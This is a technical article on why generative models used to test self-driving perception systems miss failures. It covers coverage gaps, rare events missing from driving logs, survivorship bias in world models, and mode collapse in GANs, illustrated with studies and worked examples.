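# Failures that generative test models cannot express because of limited coverage

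## How a generative model is searched for perception failures

A self-driving car needs software that turns camera images into a description of its surroundings. A central part of that software is the detector, a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("car", "person") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors make mistakes, some of them fatal. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fatal Tesla crash in which Autopilot failed to detect a truck against a bright sky.

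Engineers test detectors on recorded driving, but recordings contain few dangerous situations, and someone has to label every frame. Generative models give engineers a second source of test images. These models learn from a collection of images or videos and produce new ones that resemble them, as many as the tester can pay for. Song and colleagues found 91 studies that apply generative AI to testing driving systems, though many of these use language models to write traffic scenarios and generate no images.

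A search through a generator's output can find a failure only on an image that the generator produces. Real failures can be lost at any stage between the first recording and the final verdict.

### From recordings to a verdict

The generator is first trained on recordings. Three families of generator are common. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, one to make images and one to tell them from real ones. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from that list. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step, so that it can turn pure noise into an image.

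A trained generator works like a function, x = G(z, c), that outputs an image x. The latent input z is a list of random numbers, and the conditioning input c is whatever the user specifies, such as a text prompt, a map, or a set of object boxes. Nearby values of z tend to give similar images, which makes z worth searching.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents a current version of the pipeline for street scenes. The generator is Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general text-to-image diffusion model, further trained on real road scenes. Its conditioning input is a text prompt plus a segmentation map, which labels each pixel by type (road, car, building). The maps derive from KITTI, a public driving dataset. The detector is YOLOv8, a widely used object-detection model.

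Generated images can be wrong in ways that have nothing to do with the detector, so most pipelines pass them through a validity filter first. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, repainted frames from a driving simulator in new weather, seasons and cities to test lane-keeping systems. Their filter compared the outline of the road before and after repainting and discarded the new image if the similarity fell below 0.9. For the 87 image pairs on which human judges agreed, the filter let through 3 invalid images and discarded 16 of the 64 valid ones. They chose a strict threshold, which discards more valid images, because an invalid image can produce a false alarm.

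The last piece is a rule for deciding whether the detector failed. For example, *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark of how driving models react to sudden hazards, inserts a pedestrian or car into a real camera image. It counts the object as found if a detection of the right class has a score of at least 0.5 and overlaps the object's true box by at least 0.5, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The original image must also contain no such detection, so that a pedestrian who was already there does not count.

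That rule works because the makers know where they put the object, but nobody knows for certain what a freely generated image shows. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) separates three kinds of image that make a classifier (a model that gives a whole image one label) go wrong: valid images that still show what they should, valid images that now show something else, and invalid images. Only the first kind is the classifier's fault. Many methods instead use a weaker rule and look for a change in the prediction as the image changes. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats such a change as a signal for testers and not as a definite error, which seems right.

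### Choosing the next image

The simplest search draws z at random, generates an image from it, runs the detector, applies the failure rule and repeats. The share of images that cause failures estimates the detector's failure rate on the generator's output, but random sampling is slow when failures are rare. If one generated image in 100,000 causes a failure, the tester needs about 100,000 images on average to find the first.

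Guided search uses the detector's response to one image to choose the next. Evolutionary methods keep a population of latent inputs, recombine those on which the detector does worst, and add noise. Gradient methods compute how a small change to the generation process would shift the detector's output, then make that change. Weissl and colleagues compared the two on driving scenes and found that their gradient method needed about 6 detector evaluations per test case, while the evolutionary one needed 232. *How Do We Fail?* (2022) uses a third kind of guided search, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which disturbances to the sensor data make a perception system fail.

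A guided search finds failures quickly, but its hit count doesn't measure how often they occur because the search favors cases likely to fail. Importance sampling estimates the rate by sampling more often where failures are likely, then weighting each result down by how much it was oversampled. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) used an adaptive form of it to estimate rare failure probabilities for an automatic braking system, because plain simulation of a reasonably accurate perception system could take infeasibly many runs.

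If a search varies only z and c, guidance changes the order in which images come up and leaves the set of possible images as it was. (The gradient method of Weissl and colleagues also adjusts an auxiliary network attached to the generator, so it may reach images that the unmodified generator would hardly ever make.)

### Wiles and colleagues, 2022

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal at DeepMind used existing models to search for failures in an image classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet photo collection (*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, 2022). They generated test images with Imagen, a text-to-image model, which they used as a black box.

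Researchers gave the image generator Imagen a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and collected the images that a classifier got wrong. They grouped similar mistakes and had a captioning model, Flamingo, describe them. Then they used each description as a new Imagen prompt and measured whether the failure rate rose. Finally, they cut the caption down to the shortest phrase that still raised the failure rate. At each step they generated images until 20 had received the wrong label under study, so the total number of images shows how hard the failure was to find.

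| Object and wrong label | Plain prompt: rate (images needed) | Phrase found | With phrase: rate (images needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat as snow leopard | 0.00022% (9.1 million) | "the background is green" | 0.0032% (625,000) |
| Fly as bee | 0.0014% (1.4 million) | "it is on a flower" | 0.72% (2,800) |
| Crayfish as chainlink fence | 0.00047% (4.3 million) | "it is in a net" | 1.73% (1,200) |

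The same pattern of failures appeared in real photographs and with the two generators tested besides Imagen, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. In small samples from Google Image Search, the classifier mistook none of 30 photographs of flies for a bee, but it mistook two of 30 photographs of flies on flowers for one. For crayfish and fences, the count rose from zero to four.

Wiles and colleagues wrote that their method can demonstrate failures but "cannot prove their absence", and that the generator "may lack coverage". Their example was a lawnmower falling from the sky. The ImageNet training set contains a real picture of this, but a prompt for a photograph of a lawnmower might almost never produce one.

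### Support and coverage

A generator's support is the set of outputs to which it gives nonzero probability. Its coverage is how much of what occurs in the real world it produces often enough for a search to reach. An output that the generator almost never produces is still in its support, but a search may not reach it.

A generator's support, the set of images it can produce, is often a poor guide to what a test can find. A diffusion model that adds a little Gaussian noise at its last step has every possible image in its support, including images of falling lawnmowers, because a Gaussian density is never zero. A typical GAN has no such step. It maps a fairly short list of numbers to an image with far more pixels, so nearly every image lies outside its support. Yet a tester can rarely tell these cases apart. If a generator produces overturned lorries in one image out of a billion, a random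 search of a million images has about one chance in a thousand of finding one. For nearly every purpose, a rate of one in a billion might as well be zero, so "the generator cannot express this failure" mostly means that no feasible search is likely to find it.

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, measured how unevenly Stable Diffusion covers 100 kinds of car picture, defined by combining five car colours, five backgrounds and four body types. They generated 40,000 images from the prompt "An image of a car" and sorted them with an automatic classifier. An even spread would have given each kind 1%, but the rarest had a share below 0.01% at 95% confidence, which is about the bound that zero occurrences would give. When they instead named the colour, body type and background in the prompt, using each combination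 equally often, every kind had a share above 0.5%. Changing the prompts was enough to improve coverage, with the generator and its support unchanged.

A generative model can also overrepresent a rare case, which leaves less of the search budget for other cases. Wiles and colleagues cite an estimate that one crayfish in 10,000 turns blue, but about 9% of their generated crayfish were blue.

A large haul of failures does not show good coverage either. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied truncation, a standard setting that pulls a GAN's internal code w towards its average w̄:

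w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ between 0 and 1.

A smaller ψ makes the generated images more typical and less varied. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the tester mixed the codes of two classes until the classifier's label changed. Lowering ψ from 1 to 0.5 raised the yield of human-approved failures per starting image from 4.7% to 13.5%, but cut the average visual difference between test images from 0.424 to 0.338.

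### Four reasons a search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search, one that ends without a detector failure, has four possible explanations.

1. No failure exists. The detector handles every situation within the scope of the test. Everyone hopes for this one, and for a detector on open roads it is the least likely.
2. The generator cannot produce the images on which the detector fails, either strictly or within any feasible budget. Metzen and colleagues name this limit for their own method: if the text-to-image model cannot depict some group of people, the search will not notice that a classifier does badly on them.
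3. The generator could produce such an image, but the search did not get there. Wiles and colleagues have a neat case. Their automatic procedure settled on a green background as the thing that turns Persian cats into snow leopards. The prompt "it is walking in the snow" gives a rate of 0.016%, five times as high, and the procedure had missed it. Searches also have walls of their own making. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, varied a car's colour, angle, size and background, and found a purple SUV on a foggy beach that one detector labelled a bus in all 16 versions. Their pipeline places one object in each scene, so it cannot test one car half hidden behind another.
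4. The generator produced a failing image, and the pipeline discarded it or did not recognise it as a failure. The 16 valid images that the road-outline filter threw out could have included some. A subtler loss comes from the starting check. Weissl and colleagues accept a first driving image only if the detector already finds the requested object in it, and one of the searches that Merabishvili and colleagues ran skips any starting image that the classifier gets wrong. The check makes sense, because without a human look a wrong first answer may just mean a badly drawn object. It also removes every case in which the detector misses a well-drawn object outright, and for a car that is the failure that matters most.

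In all four cases, the search record shows the same thing, a number of images tried and zero failures found. To tell the cases apart, a tester needs evidence from outside the search, such as fresh recordings, a measurement of coverage, or a person's review of the discarded images.

### An example with four scene kinds

The losses are easy to count in an invented example where all driving falls into four scene kinds, which are classes of situations that the tester treats alike. The table gives each kind's share of real driving, its share of the generator's output and how often the detector misses what it should find.

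| Scene kind | Real share | Generated share | Detector misses | Real failures per 1,000 scenes | Generated failures per 1,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.950 | 0.960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrians at night | 0.040 | 0.037 | 1% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Cyclists with large loads | 0.009 | 0.003 | 5% | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Overturned lorries | 0.001 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| All | 1 | 1 | | 1.35 | 0.52 |

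Each failure figure is the share multiplied by the miss rate. For cyclists in real driving, that is 0.009 × 0.05 = 0.00045, or 0.45 per 1,000.

The generator's share of each scene type differs from the real one by at most one percentage point. Yet a tester who samples from it at random measures 0.52 failures per 1,000 scenes instead of the true 1.35, an underestimate of more than 60%. Most of the shortfall comes from the lorries, which make up one real scene in a thousand and 37% of real failures. A better search would find the night-time pedestrians and the loaded cyclists sooner, but it would never find a lorry, and a statistical bound computed from generated scenes would not account for lorry failures.

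The example assumes that real and generated images of the same kind are equally hard for the detector, so that it misses a generated cyclist as often as a real one. This assumption probably favors the generator. Wiles and colleagues found that their classifier failed on 16% of the real Persian cats in the ImageNet test set but on only 0.11% of the generated ones, and they suggested that the generator may make more canonical pictures. The example also takes the miss rates as given, although a detector trained on the same recordings as the generator would tend to do worst on the kinds of image that the generator leaves out.

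## Events the training recordings leave out

In the example with four kinds of scene, the generator produced no overturned lorries. The simplest explanation is that the training recordings contained none. Some events are so rare that a recording vehicle never encounters them. Others often come close to happening, but the driver prevents them.

### Rare objects and rare scenes

Public datasets show how steeply the counts fall. nuScenes is a collection of 20-second street scenes from Boston and Singapore that Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues introduced in *nuScenes* (2020), and researchers still train driving generators on it in 2026. The 850 scenes with public labels contain about 1.17 million object boxes. A few of the 23 classes show the pattern:

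| Object class | Labelled boxes | Share of all boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 493,322 | 42.3% |
| Adult pedestrian | 208,240 | 17.9% |
| Truck | 88,519 | 7.6% |
| Bicycle | 11,859 | 1.0% |
| Child | 2,066 | 0.18% |
| Animal | 787 | 0.07% |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 0.04% |
| Ambulance | 49 | 0.004% |

The dataset has 49 ambulance boxes, about one for every ten thousand car boxes. Those 49 could come from only two vehicles, because the labels cover two frames per second and an ambulance that stays in view for a whole scene gets about 40 boxes. An overturned lorry has no separate class and would presumably be labelled as a truck, so the class counts can't show whether the dataset contains one.

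Even a very large driving log can contain few examples of a rare event. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving video generator built at the Chinese company Meituan. The team wanted examples of trucks hauling large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole truck from behind, but found fewer than five clips in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

If an event occurs in a fraction p of all scenes, and the recorded scenes are independent, the chance that n scenes contain no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The overturned lorries in the earlier example appeared in one scene in a thousand. The chance that a log contains none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, for 1,000 scenes and 0.7% for 5,000 scenes. If an event occurs in one scene in ten million, even a log of a million scenes has a 90% chance of containing no example.

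### Estimating how much is missing

Nobody can list the kinds of scene that a log lacks, but the log does contain evidence of how much of real driving they make up. I. J. Good published a way to estimate it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953) and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Let n be the number of recorded scenes and N₁ the number of kinds that occur exactly once among them. The Good-Turing estimate is

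P(the next scene is of an unseen kind) ≈ N₁ / n.

Suppose a tester sorts 2,000 recorded scenes into kinds. Eight common kinds account for 1,940 scenes, ten less common kinds account for another 46, and fourteen kinds occur once each. The estimated chance that the next scene belongs to a kind not among the first 2,000 is 14/2,000, or 0.7%, so there should be about 700 such scenes in the next 100,000.

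This works because, if each of the 2,000 scenes is taken out of the log in turn, its kind still occurs among the other 1,999 unless it is one of the fourteen scenes whose kind appears only once. So 14 out of 2,000 times, the scene taken out would be of a kind not seen in the rest of the log.

The algebra gives the same answer. If kind k has probability p_k, the expected value of N₁/n is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds, and the chance that the next scene is of an unseen kind is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k)ⁿ. Each pair of terms differs only by a factor of 1 − p_k, which is almost 1 for a rare kind. For a common kind, both terms are close to zero.

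The estimate is easy to misuse on driving data. Consecutive frames aren't independent, so a tester who counts frames might record one ambulance 40 times and wrongly conclude that ambulances are well represented. Counting drives or separate encounters is safer. The result also depends on how finely the tester divides scenes into kinds. If every scene is its own kind, the estimated share of unseen scenes is 100%. The estimate doesn't measure how well the detector would do on unseen scenes, and a tiny share of scenes can account for a large share of the failures, as with the overturned lorries.

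The estimate also applies only to future scenes that come about in the same way as the recorded ones. Careful drivers prevent crashes, so an estimate based on their recordings does not apply to crashes.

### Crashes that drivers prevent

Almost all the conflicts in driving recordings ended safely, which *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a preprint from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes as survivorship bias. For example, when a child steps into the road and the driver brakes in time, the log gains another case of a child crossing unharmed. Longer recording does little to fix this, since nearly every new conflict also ends safely.

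The safe endings accurately show what attentive drivers do, but they are a poor guide to what happens after a perception failure. If a detector misses the child, the car doesn't brake, and a generator has to show what the camera would record over the next second. The logs contain almost no examples of this.

The Wisconsin researchers measured the effect in November 2026 on world models, which are video generators that continue a scene from a starting image along a vehicle path set by the user. They used 100 real accidents that involved the camera car, taken from MM-AU, a public collection of accident videos filmed from vehicles. For each accident, they started the generator about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. They gave it the image at that moment and the camera car's actual path, but no information about how other road users would move. It produced one 25-frame video per starting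 point. People then labelled each video as a collision or no collision without knowing which model had made it.

The researchers used two published driving generators, Vista and GEM, as released. They trained a third model on 7,700 clips from nuScenes and 7,939 from MM-AU, of which 6,194 show crashes. Vista and GEM produced few collisions at any starting point, though they produced more the closer they started to the impact. The researchers also ran all three models on ordinary clips to see how often they added a crash that never happened.

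| Starting clips | Vista | GEM | Model also trained on accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real accidents, 0.5 s before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| 50 collision-free clips from MM-AU | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| 100 collision-free clips from nuScenes | 1% or less | 1% or less | 1% or less |

*Each figure is the share of generated videos that contain a collision.*

Vista and GEM nearly always generated videos that avoided the collision, even when they started half a second before impact, when little about the outcome is still uncertain. The researchers sorted these avoided collisions into four groups. Most often, the camera car left the path the user had set, for example by slowing or stopping before the conflict. In another common group, the vehicles moved at matching speeds or the scene froze, so the gap between them never closed. These two groups cover nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes for both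 models. In the remaining cases, the other road user changed speed or direction, or faded out of the picture.

In one of the accidents, a van crosses the camera car's path and the real video ends in a side collision. In Vista's version the van vanished, and in GEM's the camera car stopped. Vanishing objects are a particular problem in detector tests because, if the tester's records place a van where the generator has drawn empty road, the failure rule will wrongly count a missed detection.

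The difference between 12% and 86% is much too large to be chance, since with 100 scenes the 95% intervals are about 7% to 20% and 78% to 91%. The cause is less certain because the third model had trained on thousands of other clips from the same accident collection, which gave it an advantage with the look of the footage as well as with crashes. Its training also put extra weight on the parts of the image showing other road users.

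The collision-free MM-AU clips partly answer this worry. They look like the accident clips, and the third model added a crash to only 4 of the 50. But these are easy cases, because the researchers cut them from the start of each video, before anything had gone wrong. A harder test would use near misses, where two vehicles close in on each other without crashing. A model that generated a crash whenever another vehicle came close could do well on both sets of clips and still be wrong about near misses.

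A small road trial comes closer to that test. The researchers drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart six times, and afterwards used the models to choose between driving on and braking at ten moments in each run. Before the dummy began to cross, Vista's videos led to the right choice, driving on, every time. The third model's videos did so 90% of the time, and its three mistakes were all braking slightly early. Once the dummy was crossing, Vista's videos led to braking in only 30% of cases, and the third model's in all of them. These results are encouraging, but they come from only six runs on one route.

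Vista's 9% also leaves a question open that matters for a search. Each model made one video per starting point, whereas a search can draw many latent inputs for the same starting image. If every scene had a 9% chance of a collision on each draw, 50 draws would produce at least one collision about 99% of the time. If nine scenes always ended in a collision and the other 91 never did, extra draws would achieve nothing. One video per scene can't tell these cases apart. (A user can also prescribe the other vehicle's movement, so that the model has to draw the crash without predicting it.)

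### Putting failures into the training data

Accident videos can supply the missing endings, and so can simulators, because a simulated car can drive into a wall without real damage. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) observe in *ReSim* that driving logs come almost entirely from experts, who rarely collide or leave the road. Vista, when given a path that steers off the road, produced a video that did not follow it.

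The remedy was to add clips from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to the training data. One program drove properly in the simulator, and another chose its steering and speed at random. The 88,000 simulated clips were a small part of the training data, which also included 85,000 clips from a labelled driving dataset and 4 million from online driving videos.

Yang and colleagues then measured how far generated videos strayed from the requested path, using 540 samples from a Waymo dataset that the model had not trained on. Lower scores are better, and real footage scored 0.58. Vista scored 1.89, their model without simulator clips scored 1.18, and their full model scored 0.86. The simulator clips account for about a third of the improvement over Vista.

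That test used paths that expert drivers had taken, which logs already cover. For paths that no expert would take, there is no real video to compare with, so Yang and colleagues asked people to compare videos from different models. Their model's videos got the most votes for both realism and following the path. People can judge whether a video of a car leaving the road looks right, but they may miss errors that would affect a detector.

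*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined a neural network that predicts the movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, as a list of 45 numbers such as joint angles and speeds. The available recording held 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of walking, and contained no falls. Singh trained simulators on this recording, then trained control programs for walking inside them. At most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall, but the same control programs fell in all 80 episodes when Singh ran them in a conventional physics model of the robot.

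A model can predict falls even if its training data contain none. Singh also trained a version with five prediction heads on the same recording, and it predicted a fall in every episode by about step 17, a third of a second in. Later simulators, trained on 6 million steps of broader data that included noisy and random motion, produced too many falls. A control program that fell in 1 of 80 physics episodes fell in 15.5% of the simulated ones, though Singh traced some of the trouble with these simulators to his own design mistakes. The work is a single-author preprint that uses simulated data and no physical robot, but it is a useful warning that a model can produce an unrecorded event for bad reasons and at the wrong rate.

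### How far generators go beyond their recordings

Generators produce images of scenes that nobody recorded. A model trained on pictures of elephants and pictures of shopping streets can often draw an elephant in a shopping street. If most rare events are new combinations of familiar parts, gaps in the logs might matter less than one would expect from the event counts.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video models can generate combinations of objects missing from their training data in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video diffusion models on simulated scenes of simple shapes that move and collide, where the laws of mechanics determine the correct outcome. Each test scene combined four of eight object types, which allows 70 combinations, and ten of these were kept out of training. When the training data covered 6 combinations, people judged 67%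 of the videos of new combinations physically abnormal. With 60 combinations, the figure fell to 10%. So recombination can work most of the time, but it takes broad training data.

The models did much worse when a single quantity went outside its training range. Errors were roughly ten times as large for objects moving faster or slower than any in the training data, and neither more data nor larger models solved the problem. The models seemed to imitate the most similar training example, matching colour first, then size, speed and shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model given a blue ball tended to turn it into a square.

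Real driving videos are far richer than these toy scenes, so the numbers don't carry over, but the pattern may. A generator that behaved this way would redraw an unfamiliar vehicle as the nearest familiar one. Vista's rear-end example looks similar. The camera car should run into the car ahead, but the car ahead keeps pace with it, as cars do in nearly all recorded traffic. An overturned lorry is probably between a new combination and a new thing, because lorries are familiar but driving logs contain few views of their undersides.

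The most encouraging evidence comes from robot arms. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, built Prophet, a generator that continues a video from a starting image and a sequence of arm movements. They fine-tuned it only on successful attempts from BRIDGE, a dataset of robot-arm tasks, and report that it still produced realistic failures, including the arm stopping short of its target and drifting away after touching the object.

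Only the last stage of training was restricted to successes. Before that, Prophet had trained on more than 31 million sampled trajectories from a mixture of robot datasets, and some of these may have contained failures. Zhang and colleagues support the claim with example videos but don't count how often a failure came out as it would on a real robot. The failures they describe also look like ones a model could produce by recombining things it has already seen. For example, a video of an arm stopping early combines a familiar arm with a familiar cup that doesn't move.

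The measurements of transfer to new objects are firmer. Prophet was fine-tuned on 150 demonstrations of moving other objects, then generated videos of an arm moving a carrot. Its average motion error was 1.45, compared with 1.56 to 1.89 for three other generators fine-tuned on the same data, a modest improvement over the best of the three.

The World Model that Waymo announced in February 2026 also relies on broad pretraining. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a general video world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo says this lets it simulate situations its vehicles have never encountered, such as a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex.

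These examples are strong evidence that a driving generator can produce more than its own fleet has recorded, but they don't show how much of real driving it covers. The announcement reports no measurement of coverage, such as how many requested scenes came out correctly, how varied they were, or how often a rare event appears when nobody asks for it. None of its captions describes a collision between two road users.

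Web video probably has gaps too, because people film what is striking. There must be many more videos of tornadoes than of a grey mattress on a grey road at dusk, though the mattress is more likely to cause a problem for a detector. Web videos also contain no lidar data (distance measurements made with laser pulses), which Waymo's model generates alongside the camera images. Waymo says that further training transfers what the model learned from video to lidar, but there may be few real lidar scans of elephants to check this against.

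Cheng and colleagues took a narrower approach with their tree-hauling trucks. After general training, their generator did not reliably draw rare objects on request, so they adapted it to each rare case separately. For each adaptation, half of the training clips came from the few that showed the rare object and half from ordinary driving, which kept the model from drifting away from normal scenes. They kept the original network fixed and trained only a small set of added weights for a few hundred steps.

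To test whether the results were useful, they generated 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks and added them to the 50,000 real clips used to train a detector. On a test set with 99 boxes around such trucks, the detector found 69 (69.7%), up from 1 (1.0%) without the generated clips. Its average precision on ordinary objects barely changed, from 66.7% to 66.8%. The initial 1.0% also suggests that the detector and the generator had the same weak spot before the adaptation, as expected if both learned from similar logs.

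The jump is impressive, but the test has only 99 boxes, and many probably show the same trucks. At ten frames per second, one truck in view for ten seconds would produce about that many. Cheng and colleagues don't say how many different trucks there were, and those in the test may resemble the few that the generator adapted to. A detector that has learned to find such trucks may still miss one carrying a different load.

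The same team also tried a method that needs no clips of the rare object. They used an image editor to replace a bus in the first frame of a video with a tree-hauling truck, and the generator included the truck in the following frames and the other camera views. With either method, engineers must have already seen or thought of the object, because otherwise they would have no reason to collect the clips or edit the frame.

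## Kinds of scene lost through mode collapse

A generator can also fail to produce kinds of scene that its training recordings contain, which researchers call mode collapse or mode dropping. A mode is a cluster of similar training examples, such as pedestrians at night. GANs are well known for this problem. Most current driving generators are diffusion models, which drop fewer modes, but engineers now often add a final training stage that makes these models faster and can cause them to drop more modes again.

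### How adversarial training lets a kind disappear

In a GAN, the network that tells real images from generated ones is the discriminator D. It gives each image a score between 0 (generated) and 1 (real). Training alternates between two updates:

1. The training program draws real images x and latent inputs z, then adjusts D to raise its scores on the real images and lower them on the generated images G(z).
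2. It draws new latent inputs and adjusts G to raise D's scores on the images that G makes from them.

The objective, with E for an average, is

min over G, max over D: E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) explain in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* that, in theory, the best generator matches the real distribution exactly, and the discriminator then outputs 0.5 for every image.

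A generator can come very close to matching the real distribution while omitting one kind of scene entirely. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator is D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p is the real distribution and q the generated one. Suppose overturned lorries make up 0.001 of real scenes, and the generator never draws one but is otherwise perfect. The discriminator then gives real images of overturned lorries a score of 1 and every other image a score of 0.999/1.999, or about 0.49975. The generator's update depends only on the scores of generated images, so the score of 1 never affects it. The generated images all have the same score, and no small change to one of them would raise it. In this idealised case, training gives the generator no signal to add overturned lorries.

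Real discriminators are smoother than the ideal one, and their scores may rise as images become more like lorries, which could move some generated images in that direction. But real discriminators are also much weaker. Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, cite a proof that a discriminator whose size grows only polynomially with the dimension of the data can't in general detect dropped modes.

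### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and the result depends on which of the two comes first. For scene kinds k with real shares p(k) and generated shares q(k),

forward KL = Σ p(k) ln(p(k)/q(k)),

reverse KL = Σ q(k) ln(q(k)/p(k)).

Two generators could fail in different ways on real data with two modes, 90% day scenes and 10% night scenes. One omits night scenes. The other produces both in the right proportion, but a tenth of its output is garbled images that match nothing in the real data.

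| Generator | Day | Night | Garbled | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits night | 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite | 0.105 |
| Adds garbled images | 81% | 9% | 10% | 0.105 | infinite |

For the generator without night scenes, the forward KL contains the term 0.1 × ln(0.1/0), which is infinite. The reverse KL weights each kind of scene by its share of the generated images, so the night term is zero and only 1 × ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 remains. Training that minimises reverse KL therefore penalises a missing kind of scene much less than garbled images.

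Maximum-likelihood training minimises forward KL. Li and Malik explain that the likelihood is a product over all training examples, so a model that gives any one of them almost no probability has a low likelihood overall. By contrast, the most common version of GAN training minimises reverse KL minus a bounded quantity, if the discriminator is perfect and the true distribution is available.

Li and Malik rightly doubt that last condition. A real training set is a finite list of images, and the reverse KL between a continuous generator and a finite list is undefined. So reverse KL helps explain why GANs tend to drop modes, but it doesn't describe their training exactly.

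Forward KL is infinite if the generator never draws overturned lorries, but only 0.013 if it draws them once in a billion images. The reverse KL in the second case is 0.001. Forward KL therefore rules out a share of exactly zero, but it barely penalises a share too small for any search to find.

### Crossing between separate modes

The shape of the latent space can also cause a GAN to lose scenes. A GAN draws z from a single Gaussian, and its generator G is continuous, so a small change in z makes a small change in the image. As z moves in a straight line from a point that gives a day scene to one that gives a night scene, the image changes gradually from day to night. If no real scene looks like the images in between, G must either produce some unrealistic images or generate only day scenes or only night scenes. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (2022)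 makes this argument for data with disconnected modes.

A generator can shrink the problem by crossing the gap very fast, so that few values of z land inside it. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved how steep G must then be. Let the real data consist of two round Gaussian clusters of width σ whose centres are a distance d apart, with a share λ of the data in one of them. Let L be the largest ratio between a change in the image and the change in z that caused it. An exact match requires

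L ≥ σ · exp(d²/(8σ²) − Φ⁻¹(λ)²/2),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 1 and two equal clusters, L must be at least 7 when d = 4, and nearly 3,000 when d = 8. Engineers commonly limit L to keep GAN training stable, so they have to trade stability against the ability to fit separate modes.

The bound is weaker for rare modes. If the smaller cluster holds a thousandth of the data, L only has to reach about 25 at d = 8, so this argument can't by itself explain why a generator would lose overturned lorries before night scenes. It's also unclear how separate the modes of driving data are. A lorry can enter a picture at the edge, a few pixels at a time, which gives a chain of realistic images from empty road to lorry. A tester who specifies the kind of scene through the conditioning input c can also jump between modes without moving through the gap.

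### Randomness in training as a rival explanation

Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020) argued in *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* that the objective isn't the main cause of mode drop. They kept the usual GAN objective and removed the randomness from training. The generator received the same 12,800 latent inputs throughout, one for each training image, and each update used a batch of 3,200 images, which gave about the same results as using all 12,800. Then they restored randomness, either by using smaller batches or by adding noise to the latent inputs.

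Mode dropping was measured by pairing each of 200 training images with the nearest generated image. The table gives the average difference per pixel between the paired images, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Training images | Batch of 3,200 | Batch of 50 | Batch of 3,200, noisy latent inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1.55 | 9.36 | 7.15 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4.88 | 29.49 | 32.16 |
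| Faces (FFHQ) | 6.57 | 32.57 | 33.90 |

With little randomness, the generator reproduced nearly every training image, so the objective permits full coverage. Yazici and colleagues suggest that late in training, the real and generated distributions are so close that sampling noise obscures the remaining difference, and the discriminator fits the noise.

However, the generator in the left-hand column had memorised its training set. A tester needs new images, and modes went missing again once the latent inputs varied. The experiment also avoids the problem of crossing gaps, because a generator that only ever receives 12,800 fixed points can produce anything between those points. It is therefore good evidence that randomness makes mode dropping worse, but weak evidence that the other causes don't matter.

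### What GANs left out

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, went looking for the missing objects themselves. They ran a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. Then they compared how much area each class took up. To condense the comparison into one number they defined the Fréchet segmentation distance,

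FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½),

where μ_g and μ_t are the average pixel counts per class in the generated and training images, and Σ_g and Σ_t are the covariances of those counts. The distance is zero if both match. For three GANs that had trained on photographs of bedrooms, they found:

| Images compared with real bedrooms | FSD |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
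| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| A second sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

StyleGAN was by far the best of the three, but it still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. A Progressive GAN for church images generated too few people, cars and fences.

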